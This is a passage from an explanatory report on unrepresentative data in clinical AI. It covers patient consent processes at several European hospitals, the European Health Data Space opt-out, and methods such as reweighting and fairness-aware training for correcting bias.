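The tool needs the data, the outcomes a model would learn to predict, and a list of recorded attributes, such as age, sex or clinic. It does not need a finished clinical model or any information about the wider population. For each attribute, it calculates utility and detectability. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the data alone. A ruler that appears mainly in images of cancers has high utility,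 but a model cannot exploit it if someone crops it out of every image. The risk that a model will exploit an attribute is greatest when both utility and detectability are high.

The team tested the tool on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, after leaving out any with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
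| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. Skin colour scored zero because knowing it did not help to predict cancer in this collection, but a model could still work less well on dark skin. A collection with almost no images of dark skin could also score zero, because the tool detects misleading associations and does not check whether a group has enough patients.

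In a test of recognising stigmatising language in 5,201 extracts from medical notes, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. But specialty can be a proxy for both race and sex, since all the obstetric patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The third test used 34,386 intensive-care records. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. The tool can therefore help find cases where a model might treat a sparse record as a sign of good health.

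Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by inserting an artificial marker linked to the outcome and then reversing the link in the test data. For markers with about the same utility as the riskiest real attributes, the area under the curve fell by around 0.2. This is a worst case, because real conditions would seldom reverse a link so completely.

The tool can examine only attributes that someone recorded. In the intensive-care test, the team also merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients, including Guatemalan and Honduran, so the audit could not examine the smallest groups separately. Drenkow and colleagues describe the results as hypotheses that people who know the clinical field must interpret.

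### Checking again after deployment

Staff will also use a system on patients who refused to share their data. Its first months of use may therefore be the hospital's first chance to check how well it works for people missing from the training and test data, if the law lets the hospital examine their records for this purpose.

The hospital should calculate the same measures for the same groups as before, but the system's alarms complicate the comparison. If a nurse responds to an alarm and prevents a deterioration, the alarm looks false in the records because the patient did not deteriorate. If staff respond faster to some groups than others, the system's apparent accuracy will differ between groups even if its predictions are equally good for all of them. The hospital therefore also needs to record what staff did after each alarm.

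According to AuntMinnie, the research group MIT Critical Data has proposed that after a device reaches the market, it be tested in trials of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals, with group comparisons planned in advance. Such trials would be a big improvement on current practice, but they may still include too few patients from some groups. If 10% of patients have the outcome and a group makes up 10% of the trial, a trial of 2,000 would include about 20 cases from that group. To get more, hospitals would have to pool results or keep collecting cases for years.

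### Patients whom an audit by age, sex and race can miss

Hospitals rarely record patients' doubts or unmet information needs. A dataset can therefore match the hospital's population on every recorded characteristic and still leave out many of the patients with such doubts or needs.

Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 men and 1,000 women for consent. In each group, 300 people have a serious unanswered question, and 100 of them agree. Of the other 700, 560 agree. The dataset then contains 660 men and 660 women, so its sex ratio matches that of the patients, and an audit by sex would not reveal a problem. But people with unanswered questions make up only 15% of the dataset, compared with 30% of the patients. If these patients also tend to have illnesses they want to keep private, the model may work less well for them, and no column in the data would identify them as a group.

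Hospitals could learn more about these losses without using the records of people who refused. Instead of recording only "no consent", they could start by counting separately the patients whom staff did not approach, could not reach, or judged unable to consent. They could also keep separate counts of patients who did not reply, declined to hear the information, or heard it and refused. Staff could also note which language a patient needed and whether the information was available in it. The German nurses recorded much of this, but the reason they noted most often for refusals was ambiguous.

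Asking patients an optional question, "Was there anything you still wanted to know?", would make it clearer why some refuse. The hospital should ask everyone after they have decided, including those who agreed, because asking only those who refused could feel like pressure to reconsider. Patients could answer on an anonymous slip with a broad age band, and the hospital could publish the totals, except very small ones. Nobody would use the answers to contact a patient again.

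The hospital cannot tell from anonymous totals whether the people who refused were sicker. To find out, it would have to link their answers to their medical records, which is close to what they refused. It could ask them for separate permission to keep one or two facts, such as their age and main diagnosis, but those who agreed might again differ from those who did not.

Patients who consent despite doubts can also provide indirect evidence about those who refuse. Their records are already in the dataset, so if they let the hospital link their survey answers to those records, the hospital can test whether a model makes more errors for them than for patients without doubts. A gap would suggest that people who refused for similar reasons might also get worse predictions, although the two groups may differ medically. The test would need many hospitals, because the survey in the German emergency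 departments found only 20 consenting patients who said they had not understood the written information, and few of them would have had any given outcome.

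## Changing how patients are informed, asked and recruited

A hospital that knows where its consent process loses patients can change the process. It should judge any change by whether it helps patients decide and whether it makes the data more representative. A change may do only one of these. A clearer form, for example, may improve patients' decisions but shrink the dataset, because some patients who would otherwise have signed without reading will refuse.

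A higher overall consent rate is not enough to answer either question, because it can rise while a group's share of the dataset falls. In the earlier example, the group makes up 20% of eligible patients but only 13.5% of the dataset, because half of its members consent, compared with 80% of other patients. The overall consent rate is 74%. If a new leaflet raises only the other patients' rate, to 90%, the overall rate rises to 82% but the group's share falls to 12.2%. If interpreters instead raise the group's rate to 70%, the overall rate reaches only 78%, but the group's share rises to 17.9%.

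### A consent screen built around patients' values

Leimstädtner and colleagues designed their Value-Centered Consent Interface on the principle that a good decision is based on relevant knowledge and fits what the person cares about. People short of time tend to decide by habit, and many consent screens exploit this by preselecting the answer the data collector wants.

The new screen lists each proposed use of the data separately, in sentences with the same structure, stating who would receive which data and why. Each use has a Yes and a No button, with neither preselected, and the user has to choose before moving on. When the user first presses "Accept", the button turns grey for 10 seconds and the screen shows a request to think about the selection, which the user can still change. In the fullest version, the user has already answered a privacy questionnaire, and the screen also shows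 a rating, from "weak" to "strong", of how well their choices match their answers. The rating appears beside a drawing of two waves that move further out of step as the mismatch grows.

In January 2023 the team tested the screen online with 227 paid crowd workers, who imagined trying out a health data platform and made decisions about four kinds of data-sharing. All of them saw the pause. The team measured each person's concern about privacy with ten questions and compared it with the number of uses they accepted. A gap of zero between the two means that the person's choices fitted their stated values perfectly.

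| Group | People | Gap before the pause | Gap after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt, questionnaire afterwards | 84 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Questionnaire first, then general prompt | 63 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Questionnaire first, then prompt with value feedback | 80 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The final gap was significantly smaller with value feedback (0.54) than with the general prompt alone (0.62, p = 0.018), but not significantly smaller than in the group that had only filled in the questionnaire first (0.56, p = 0.281). Pausing alone had no significant effect.

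This is weak evidence that the feedback worked. More than half of the difference between 0.54 and 0.62 existed before anyone saw the feedback, and people who saw it did not significantly improve on their own first choices. The questionnaire may have caused most of the difference by making people think about privacy, or the groups may have differed by chance. The reported p-values also correspond to tests for an effect in one direction only. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.036 for the main result, and the team did not correct for running several tests.

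An earlier experiment by members of the team found that a pause helped people when the screen preselected an answer. Requiring an active choice may therefore remove most of the problem the pause was meant to solve, as Leimstädtner and colleagues suggest. Hospitals would benefit, because two equal buttons are much easier to build than a system that measures patients' values.

The experiment also suggests that helping people make decisions that match their privacy concerns could lead them to share less data. Participants' average concern was about 5.8 on a seven-point scale. At that level, a gap above 0.5 can arise only if someone shares more than their concern would suggest, so closing the gap means sharing less. The benefit of the feedback was clearest among people with above-average concern, whose gap was 0.53 with feedback and 0.66 with the general prompt.

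The team did not measure representativeness, which would have been nearly impossible with a fictional platform that had no patients. About 80% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were unlike the patients who are least likely to get through a nine-page form. The team also reports many problems with the quality of the crowd workers' answers.

Before showing the screen to patients, the team consulted seven experts in fields such as medicine and ethics. The experts objected to calculating a score from patients' values, because data protection law requires hospitals to process no more personal data than necessary. The team removed the score, so patients never tried the kind of feedback that had produced the significant result. In the revised version, patients answer open questions about what matters to them and see their answers again during the pause. The team also split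 the consent text into short pages with a menu, and added a video, answers to common questions and pop-up explanations of difficult terms.

Twelve psychosomatic inpatients used this version to make a hypothetical decision, which took them 18 minutes on average. They rated it 6.7 out of 7 for ease and 6 for clarity, and found the video particularly helpful. Seeing their own answers again gave them a greater sense of control, and one patient reread the options and briefly considered changing a choice. Another warned that some of the words might be too hard for people who speak German as a second language. The ratings suggest that patients liked this version, but the team did not compare it with the paper form or test what patients had understood, so the study does not show whether it improved their decisions.

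### Who asks, and where

Three hospitals have compared ways of informing patients. In Freiburg, Hans and colleagues approached patients in the emergency department, later on a ward, or by telephone after they had gone home.

| Where approached | Patients | Gave a decision | Consented | Share of decisions | Share of all approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 14 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 64% |
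| Ward | 28 | 27 | 23 | 85% | 82% |
| Telephone | 109 | 52 | 36 | 69% | 33% |

Judging by patients' decisions, asking by telephone worked as well as asking in person in the emergency department. But so many forms were never returned that only a third of the patients approached by telephone ended up in the dataset.

Hans and colleagues did not assign patients to these routes at random, and the ward patients were ill enough to be admitted. The difference in consent among those who decided was not statistically significant, and if two or three patients in the emergency department had answered differently, the consent rate there would have changed by around 20 percentage points. The difference in unreturned forms is much too large to be chance, though only patients at home had to post a form.

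The unreturned forms also left women under-represented in the data. Women made up half of the eligible patients but 38% of those who consented, and their odds of dropping out were 2.5 times men's after adjustment for the route and other factors. Letting people sign during the telephone call, if the law allowed it, might therefore increase both the number of participants and the share who are women, but nobody has tested this.

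*Secondary use of health care data and left-over biosamples* (Roschka, Leddig and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a controlled comparison at the university hospital in Greifswald. Some patients heard about broad consent at the admission desk, from the employee who had just admitted them. Others had to walk about 70 metres to a separate room, where a different employee explained it. Staff rotas and queue length determined where patients went, so the study was quasi-randomised. Patients knew that the consent was hypothetical.

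About 40% of patients in each group were interested in taking part. All 157 interested patients at the desk stayed for the explanation, but 101 of the 211 who were sent to the other room never arrived. Almost everyone who heard the explanation then agreed (all 157 at the desk and 103 of 105 in the room). Of everyone invited, 41% of the desk group and 19% of the room group agreed to the use of both their data and their leftover samples, mainly because so many patients did not make the short walk to the other room.

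The desk was better for collecting data, but it is less clear that it was better for helping patients decide. Of the 157 patients at the desk, 8 asked a question, compared with 18 of the 106 who took part in the room. Patients who walked to the room may have been more interested to begin with, or a quieter place may make it easier to ask questions. Of the patients who used the room, 62% thought two rooms were necessary to make clear that consent was independent of admission, while none of the patients at the desk thought so. Nearly all participants in both groups said they had decided freely.

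The largest study, *General consent* by Allenbach, Kramer and colleagues, analysed the records of 178,223 adults whom Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland told about its version of broad consent between 2012 and 2022. Over the decade the hospital used four methods: a conversation with staff employed for the purpose, a conversation with ward staff, a letter before the visit and a letter after it.

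Compared with a conversation with dedicated staff, the odds that a patient gave any answer were 4.4 times as high with ward staff, 0.12 times as high with a letter before the visit and 0.07 times as high with a letter afterwards. If, for example, 90% of patients answered dedicated staff, about 98% would answer ward staff, 52% would answer an earlier letter and 39% would answer a later one.

The method had much less effect on what patients answered. Among those who responded, the odds of agreeing were 1.6 times as high with ward staff as with dedicated staff, and about 0.9 times as high with either kind of letter. As with the walk in Greifswald, most of the patients lost when a letter is used drop out before they decide.

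These results are observational. The hospital introduced its methods gradually, so differences between departments and years may explain part of the effect even after statistical adjustment. More importantly for representativeness, the analysis assumed that each method had the same effect on all patients, so it cannot show whether a conversation on the ward narrows the gap between groups such as Swiss and foreign patients, or raises both groups' rates without changing it.

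Patients' stated preferences are a poor guide to how they should be informed. In a survey that the Lausanne team posted with the consent form, 73% of respondents said that written information with a hotline was enough, but the survey mostly reached people for whom a letter works. 70% of respondents said that they had consented or intended to, whereas only 34% of all patients informed in that period consented. Similarly, 2% of respondents did not intend to answer the consent request, but 54% of patients never answered it.

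### Translation, extra time and a second request

None of the three studies measured the effect of translation. The Freiburg and Greifswald studies excluded patients who spoke too little German. The Lausanne study offered its survey in five other languages on request, but patients asked only for the English version, perhaps because those who could not read the French letter never learned of the offer. Translations may do little good if patients have to request them in the hospital's language.

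Asking patients in their own languages could considerably increase the number who consent. In the four German emergency departments, nurses recorded a language barrier for about 125 patients. If the hospitals had asked these patients in their own languages, and they had agreed at a rate between that of migrant patients in Nijmegen (45%) and the German study's overall rate (58.5%), another 56 to 73 patients would have joined the 313 who consented. The increase might be smaller, because some of the 125 also had other difficulties. But nearly all of the additional patients would come from groups that the existing process leaves out, which would not be true of those recruited by a better letter in German.

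Another reason to use plain language is that people ask for it. Of 406 suggestions in the Lausanne survey, 130 were to simplify or shorten the documents. Messages to the hospital's hotline and mailbox give a better idea of what the documents fail to explain. In 350 of the 4,737 messages, people asked why the patient had received the form. In 320, they asked for help in understanding or completing it, and in 220, they asked whether someone who felt too old or too ill, or had misunderstood its purpose, needed to fill it in. A sentence saying that researchers also need data from old and very ill patients would answer many people in the last group, but nobody has tested whether it would bring more of them into the dataset.

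Researchers in Greifswald offered every participant extra time to decide, with either a second visit on the ward or a form to return later. Only one of 263 accepted, and that person never returned the form. This seems to conflict with the Berlin team's workshops, where patients complained of having too little time. But the Greifswald participants had already shown an interest and heard a five- to eight-minute explanation, and their answer had no consequences. More usefully, 22% would have liked to read about the subject at home before admission. A hospital could enclose the information with the appointment letter for planned admissions, but not for emergencies.

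More patients give a decision when they are sent a reminder. From January 2018 to April 2020, Lausanne sent one letter, and 39% of patients who received it gave a decision. From May 2020, it sent a reminder after six weeks to those who had not replied, and the share rose to 55%. The share of responders who agreed fell from 81% to 76%. These figures imply that consent rose from about 32% to 42% of the patients informed by letter, and refusals from about 7% to 13%. The reminder seems to have prompted some patients to agree and others to refuse. However, the pandemic began at about the same time and may have changed how people felt about medical research.

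Patients whom the Lausanne hospital informed several times were less likely to respond than those it informed once. The hospital mostly repeated the information to people who had already failed to reply, so this does not mean that repetition puts people off. Allenbach and colleagues recommend asking such patients again in a better setting, for instance at a planned appointment instead of after an accident. The recommendation is sensible because emergency patients were less likely to respond and to agree, but the study did not test it.

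None of the three hospitals has tested recruitment through community organisations. It might help people whom no research team has ever approached, such as the British Muslims who were visited at their mosque. A hospital could test this by having local organisations explain data-sharing in some districts before others, then comparing consent between the districts by language and birthplace. Counting only the people who came to a meeting would not be enough, because they might have agreed anyway.

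### Including patients unless they object

No consent form reaches everyone, and the simplest way to include people who never respond is to stop requiring a response. In The Conversation, a group of Canadian health-data researchers defend some use of data without consent because it covers marginalised patients better. They compare inclusion in health data to the right to be counted in a census.

The Nijmegen hospital's records allow a rough estimate of how much an opt-out would help, because they distinguish patients who refused from those who did not respond. The right-hand column below assumes that everyone who refused would also have objected under an opt-out, and that everyone who did not respond would have been included.

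| Patients | Included under opt-in | Included under an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the Netherlands | 74% | 92% |
| Born in Turkey | 48% | 80% |
| Born in Morocco | 45% | 75% |
| Born in Syria | 44% | 87% |
| Aged 80 or over | 54% | 94% |

With an opt-out, the oldest patients would no longer be under-represented, and Syrian-born patients barely would be. Moroccan-born patients still would be, because a quarter of them refused. An opt-out therefore corrects much better for patients who don't respond than for those who refuse out of distrust.

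In practice even more patients would stay in the data, because many would not know it was being reused. Almost nobody withdrew under Nijmegen's old opt-out, but most patients did not know about the reuse. An opt-out can thus make a dataset nearly complete without helping patients decide whether to take part. The patients least likely to learn of their right to object are presumably also the least likely to answer a consent form, so an opt-out would include them but give them the least control over their data.

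Control over health records matters to many people, particularly when the records are held by family doctors. Braunack-Mayer, Adams and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,604 Australians for *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data*. More than 90% would share these records for their own care, but the study's headline figure for sharing them for research is 36%. Support was higher, at about half, when the question named a purpose such as research instead of the people who would receive the data. About a quarter of respondents were undecided on many of the questions, so they had no settled view that a default could reflect.

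The usual cautionary example is England's care.data programme, under which the National Health Service planned to extract data from family doctors' records unless patients objected. Braunack-Mayer and colleagues report that the plan was lawful, but patients and doctors protested so strongly that the health service suspended it and later abandoned it. They conclude that such a scheme also needs a "social licence", meaning that the public regards it as legitimate and trusts those who run it. The Canadian researchers accept much of this. They want the public to have more say in how researchers use data without consent, and warn that researchers who ignore public opinion could lose the trust that work with under-represented groups depends on.

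The dispute is partly about which patients are harmed when they miss a message. Opt-in leaves out people who would have been happy to contribute, while opt-out takes control away from people who would have objected. A hospital can reduce both harms by making sure that the message arrives, but it must still decide how to treat patients who don't reply. Even consent systems sometimes let researchers use these patients' data. Swiss law allows this in exceptional cases, which was one of the points that patients in Lausanne understood least.

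### The opt-out in the European Health Data Space

The European Union has chosen an opt-out for its European Health Data Space. The regulation creating it, signed in February 2025, lets researchers, public bodies and companies, including developers of medical AI, apply to use health data from across the Union. A national health data access body examines each application and grants a permit if the purpose is allowed and the data are necessary. Users then work with the data in a secure computing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data.

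Article 71 gives everyone the right to opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their mind later. The right has limits:

- An opt-out does not affect permits that an authority has already issued, which can last up to ten years and be extended once.
- It does not cover anonymised data, or data in which the holder can no longer identify the person.
- A member state may pass a law that gives public health bodies, or organisations working for public authorities, access to opted-out data. The purpose must be public health or research of important public interest, and the applicant must be unable to get the data another way in time.

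The regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, but most of its rules on secondary use start on 26 March 2029, and some categories of data follow in 2031. There are therefore no results yet on who will opt out or whether the data will be more representative than data collected with consent. The European Commission must evaluate the opt-out's effects on research, public health and fundamental rights by March 2033.

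While the EU was still considering the opt-out, Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says* reported that health and pharmaceutical groups warned it could cause "scientific damage". They feared that even this much choice would leave gaps in the data. BBMRI-ERIC, a European network of biobanks, published a position paper, *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), in which patient advocates accept that national law will govern the details but want countries to apply the right to opt out in similar ways.

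Their concern is justified, because each country will run its own system. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) explain in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* that an opt-out in one country does not carry over to another. Someone treated in both Hungary and Austria may have to object twice, in two languages. Countries may also let people exclude only some data, such as genetic data, or only some purposes. A partial opt-out could keep a patient's blood tests in the dataset while excluding the data they worry about, but each added choice makes the form harder to understand.

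The non-binding guideline acknowledges that opt-outs can bias datasets. It recommends plain language, translations, printed and audio versions, in-person help for those who need it, and testing the materials with patients. It also recommends training doctors and nurses to discuss the subject. These measures matter because the regulation does not require anyone to notify people individually, and public notices can meet the general duty to inform. If governments rely on a website, the European system could repeat Nijmegen's experience on a much larger scale.

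### Informing patients without pressing them

The guideline also shows how easily informing patients can turn into persuading them. Misek and colleagues say that authorities should stay neutral, should not present opting out as undesirable, and should not assume that people who understand more will object less. But they also want to reduce "unnecessary opt-outs" and say that success depends on making secondary use "the norm rather than the exception". An official who is judged by the number of opt-outs has a reason to put reducing them ahead of staying neutral.

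The same risk exists on the ward. Lausanne's patients may have consented more often when ward staff asked because they trusted the staff and could ask questions, or because they found it hard to refuse people they depended on for care. Either explanation would fit the high consent rate. In Greifswald, everyone asked at the admission desk agreed, and patients reported no fear of being disadvantaged. But no real consent was involved, so refusing would have had no consequences for them.

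Pressure would also fall most heavily on the patients whom better consent procedures are meant to protect, because people who depend on the hospital, struggle with the language or fear worse treatment are the easiest to push into signing. The dataset would then look more representative, but the patients' questions would remain unanswered. If they later felt deceived, they might withhold information from their doctors or avoid care altogether, as some people in north-east England said they would.

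Honest information will sometimes lower the consent rate. Cancer Research UK's *Data science* (2026) argues for broad consent, partly on the grounds that pooling studies can improve the representation of underserved groups, but it gives no figures. Since April 2026, the charity has required consent forms in the research it funds to state that researchers may share data with companies and with organisations abroad. These were the two most common worries among the Lausanne respondents who had any. Some patients will refuse when they read the clause, but they would have more reason to feel misled if they found out afterwards.

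A hospital can check whether patients feel pressured to consent by reporting refusals and unanswered requests separately and by asking a sample of patients a week later what they agreed to. It can also make withdrawing as easy as signing. Lausanne's reminder did well on the first check because it increased refusals as well as consent. An intervention that led almost all non-responders to agree would need closer scrutiny.

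Some groups may still refuse more often than others after the hospital has translated the form, answered their questions and given them time to decide. The hospital should respect those refusals, and will have to deal with the missing records in the model or in how staff use it.

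## Correcting the model or limiting its use

When some patients remain missing from the data, a developer can change how the model learns from the available records. The hospital can also change how staff respond to the model's output, or stop using the model for some patients.

### Counting some patients more than others

Inverse-probability weighting makes each patient in the dataset stand in for similar patients who are missing:

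weight = 1 / chance of being included

The invented hospital's consent process and completeness filter kept 3,584 of the 8,000 patients in group A (44.8%) and 200 of the 2,000 in group B (10%). Weighting the included patients by the inverse of these rates makes each one in group A count as about 2.23 people and each one in group B as 10. This restores the groups' true shares of 80% and 20% in the average loss that training minimises.

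Unequal weights make estimates for the whole population less precise. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the invented hospital this is about 2,640, although the dataset has 3,784 records. The weights also add no information about group B. If only 3 of its 20 patients with fast breathing happened to deteriorate, weighting makes them count as 30 of 200, and the model still learns a risk of 15% instead of the true 30%.

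Weighting depends on the same two conditions as the upper limit on a model's loss described earlier. First, every kind of patient must have had some chance of inclusion, so weighting cannot represent patients whom staff never asked because they needed an interpreter. Second, the recorded characteristics must explain who entered the dataset. In the earlier example of unrecorded frailty, weighting would only make the fitter patients count more heavily. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) warns that when this second condition fails, weighting changes the estimates and can give a false sense that the bias has gone. It suggests considering the Heckman correction, which can account for unmeasured causes of selection but relies on its own assumptions.

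A simulation in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows that weighting the data can fail when the characteristic that influences who gets tested is not measured. The model learned from patients whom doctors had tested, and a factor hidden from the model influenced their selection. Without weights, the model ranked patients the wrong way round. Weights based on the one recorded feature changed nothing, but weights that used the hidden factor raised the area under the curve to 0.638.

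Calculating weights also requires some data on the people who are missing. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* notes that such data may be limited or unavailable. For patients who refused, a hospital may have little more than age and sex.

Weighting can remove much of the bias when there is a good comparison source. UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people, and only 5.5% joined. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 participants with census records of 687,491 people who would have been eligible. It estimated each participant's chance of joining from characteristics recorded in both sources, such as age, education, home ownership and self-reported health. Weights based on these estimates raised the share of participants reporting poor health from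 4.4% to 8.5%, compared with 9.3% in the census.

Weighting also removed an average of 87% of the bias in a set of associations, such as the one between employment and poor health. This test favoured weighting, because the weights used the same variables as the associations. When van Alten and colleagues left both variables in an association out of the weights, about 69% of the bias still disappeared. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to 32% of the original, which is a much smaller problem for a collection of half a million people than for a hospital with 200 patients from a group. The census also has no question about distrust of hospitals, so weights of this kind can correct for distrust only as far as it correlates with age, education and similar variables.

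Estimated weights may also reduce bias less than the true weights would. *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* found that, in simulations of gene-activity studies, the true weights reduced average bias from 73.6% to 24.4%, while estimated weights reduced it to 44.5%.

### Copies, synthetic patients and the worst-served group

Oversampling copies the records of an under-represented group. The invented hospital would need 896 records from group B to restore the group's 20% share, so each of the 200 existing records would appear four or five times. This has much the same effect as weighting. Tan and colleagues, who studied intensive-care data, note that copies add no new information and that a model can fit the few copied patients too closely. The hospital could instead discard records from group A until 800 remained. Under the square-root rule used earlier,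 group A's excess error would then rise from 0.033 to 0.071, while group B's would stay at 0.141.

Synthetic records describe artificial patients. Developers can create them by blending the records of similar real patients, as in the Minnesota dementia study. If a 70-year-old with a breathing rate of 22 and a 74-year-old with a rate of 26 both deteriorated, the software adds a 72-year-old with a rate of 24 who also deteriorated. This record adds no new observation, only the assumption, which may be reasonable, that patients between the two would also deteriorate. More advanced generators learn the general pattern of a dataset and draw new patients from it. They can add new information only if they were also trained on other data, such as images of a skin disease on dark skin that the hospital does not have.

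Synthetic patient records reproduce the errors in the real records they are generated from. If 15% of group B's records show the outcome when the true rate is 30%, about 15% of the group's synthetic records will show it too. Testing the model on synthetic patients would hide the problem, because the test would rely on the same assumptions as the generator.

Worst-group training changes what the algorithm minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, while worst-group training looks for the model with the smallest value of:

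max(group A's average loss, group B's average loss)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 for group A and 0.50 for group B, and another has losses of 0.25 and 0.40. If group B makes up 5.3% of the data, the average losses are 0.216 and 0.258, so ordinary training selects the first model. Worst-group training selects the second because its highest group loss is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the first.

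This method adds no information except each patient's group. With only 200 patients from group B, a flexible model can reduce the group's training loss by memorising them, without predicting any better for new patients. If group B's outcomes are harder to predict because its records lack important facts, the method may worsen predictions for group A with little benefit to group B. The method also cannot protect a group that the dataset does not record.

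### Adding records from other hospitals

Real records from elsewhere contain new information, but they may describe patients or practices unlike the hospital's own. Tan and colleagues tested this trade-off using records from 12 American hospitals, each with more than 2,000 intensive-care patients. The share of Black patients ranged from about 1% to just over half.

For each hospital, the team trained a model on 1,000 of its records and tested it on 400 others. They then added another 1,000 records, either from the same hospital or from one of the others, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group. In a separate experiment, they added records from only one ethnic group. They used three types of model: logistic regression (which adds up weighted risk factors), a series of decision trees, and a neural network designed for sequences of data.

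Adding records from the same hospital generally helped, but adding records from elsewhere often helped more. At one hospital, adding records from any source made the logistic regression more accurate overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always less accurate for patients classed as "Other". At another, every addition raised the area under the curve overall but lowered it for Black patients. Adding outside data generally made the neural network less accurate overall.

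A hospital could not reliably choose a source of additional records by the group's share of those records, by which other hospital had the most patients from the group, or by which had patients most similar to its own. All three rules helped the neural network with Black patients, but not with the other groups. The gap between predicted and true outcome rates mattered more, but a hospital can choose records to narrow that gap only if it knows the true rate, which selective consent may have hidden.

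The team also tried recalibrating the models after training. They used data from 200 held-back patients to rescale the scores so that predicted risks matched observed outcomes. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst source of extra records.

| Group | Recalibrated? | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
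| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining extra data with recalibration gives the best results and reduces the harm in the worst cases. Their figures support the second claim only for white patients. For the other two groups, the worst source of extra data did more harm after recalibration. One likely reason is that the 200 patients used for recalibration were mostly white.

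These figures are rough because, at the hospital with the fewest Black patients, a test set of 400 would contain about six of them. The "best" source can also be identified only from the test results. Results from a second dataset, collected at a Boston hospital, are rough too. When the team added emergency admissions to a model that predicted deaths among urgent admissions, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy for one group fell by 4.2 points. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether this group was Black or Asian patients, and the urgent data included only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients.

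### Training a model to be equally certain about every group

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (August 2026) reported that a training framework narrowed gaps in missed diagnoses without lowering overall accuracy. The research appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method.

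The framework is for models that match images with written descriptions. For each training image, it measures how much more closely the image matches the correct description, such as "malignant", than the best-matching wrong one. A large difference means that the model is certain and correct. The framework then compares these certainty scores between groups, defined by age and sex together, and adds a penalty if they are distributed differently:

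total loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × difference between the groups' certainty scores

Developers need to know patients' groups only while training the model, so clinics do not have to enter them when using it. Zhang and colleagues compared the framework with other corrections on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The gap in the table is the share of cancers detected in the best-served of six groups minus the share detected in the worst-served.

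| Training method | Area under the curve | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 50 |
| Oversampling | 0.96 | 31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 28 |
| Worst-group training | 0.92 | 46 |
| New framework | 0.97 | 26 |

Under the new framework, the model missed 46 of the 379 cancers in the test data, compared with 64 under standard training. Simple reweighting achieved most of the same reduction in the gap. Worst-group training made the model less accurate overall and did not help women aged 40 or under, the group for whom standard training had worked worst.

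The paper's counts of missed cancers in each group imply gaps of about 28 points under standard training and 20 with the framework, both smaller than those in the table. The results for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, contain a similar discrepancy. The groups in that analysis also took account of race. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap fell from 41 to 31 points, with no significant change in the area under the curve (0.71 before and 0.72 after), but the counts by group imply a gap of about 30 points before and 32 after. The evidence that the framework reduces missed diagnoses is therefore better than the evidence that it narrows the gap. Even with the framework, the model missed 521 of 721 glaucoma cases, down from 549.

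On about 12,000 skin images from another collection, the reported gap was 15 points with the framework and 23 without it. The area under the curve was 0.76 with the framework and 0.77 with standard training. None of the skin tests compared patients by skin colour, so they do not show whether the framework helps people with dark skin. In the main test, the youngest group of women had only 13 cancers, and the framework found three more of them.

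A model with a small accuracy gap between groups can also perform poorly overall. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced differences in accuracy between groups by 69%, but overall accuracy was 53.15%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

### Different alarm thresholds for different groups

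A hospital can also leave the model unchanged and change the score at which staff respond. In the invented chest X-ray example, every score in group B was 10 points lower than in group A, and with a threshold of 50 the model missed half of group B's findings. With a threshold of 40 for group B, the model would detect three of the group's four findings, as it does in group A. False alarms in group B would rise from none to one in four, as in group A.

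The same correction would work in the example where sicker patients in group B rarely consented. A patient in that group with a true risk of 30% receives a predicted risk of 15%, so an alarm threshold of 15% for group B would treat equally ill patients alike. But the hospital would have to know how much selection had distorted the scores. If group B's scores are lower because its patients really are at lower risk, a lower threshold sends staff to patients who need them less.

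Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms when the model is bad at distinguishing a group's sick patients from its healthy ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in a group are sick, and the model detects 60 of them while wrongly flagging 45 healthy people. Lowering the threshold to detect 80 might raise the number of false alarms to 180. The extra 135 may be worthwhile if each one means that a nurse takes another look, but less so if each leads to a biopsy.

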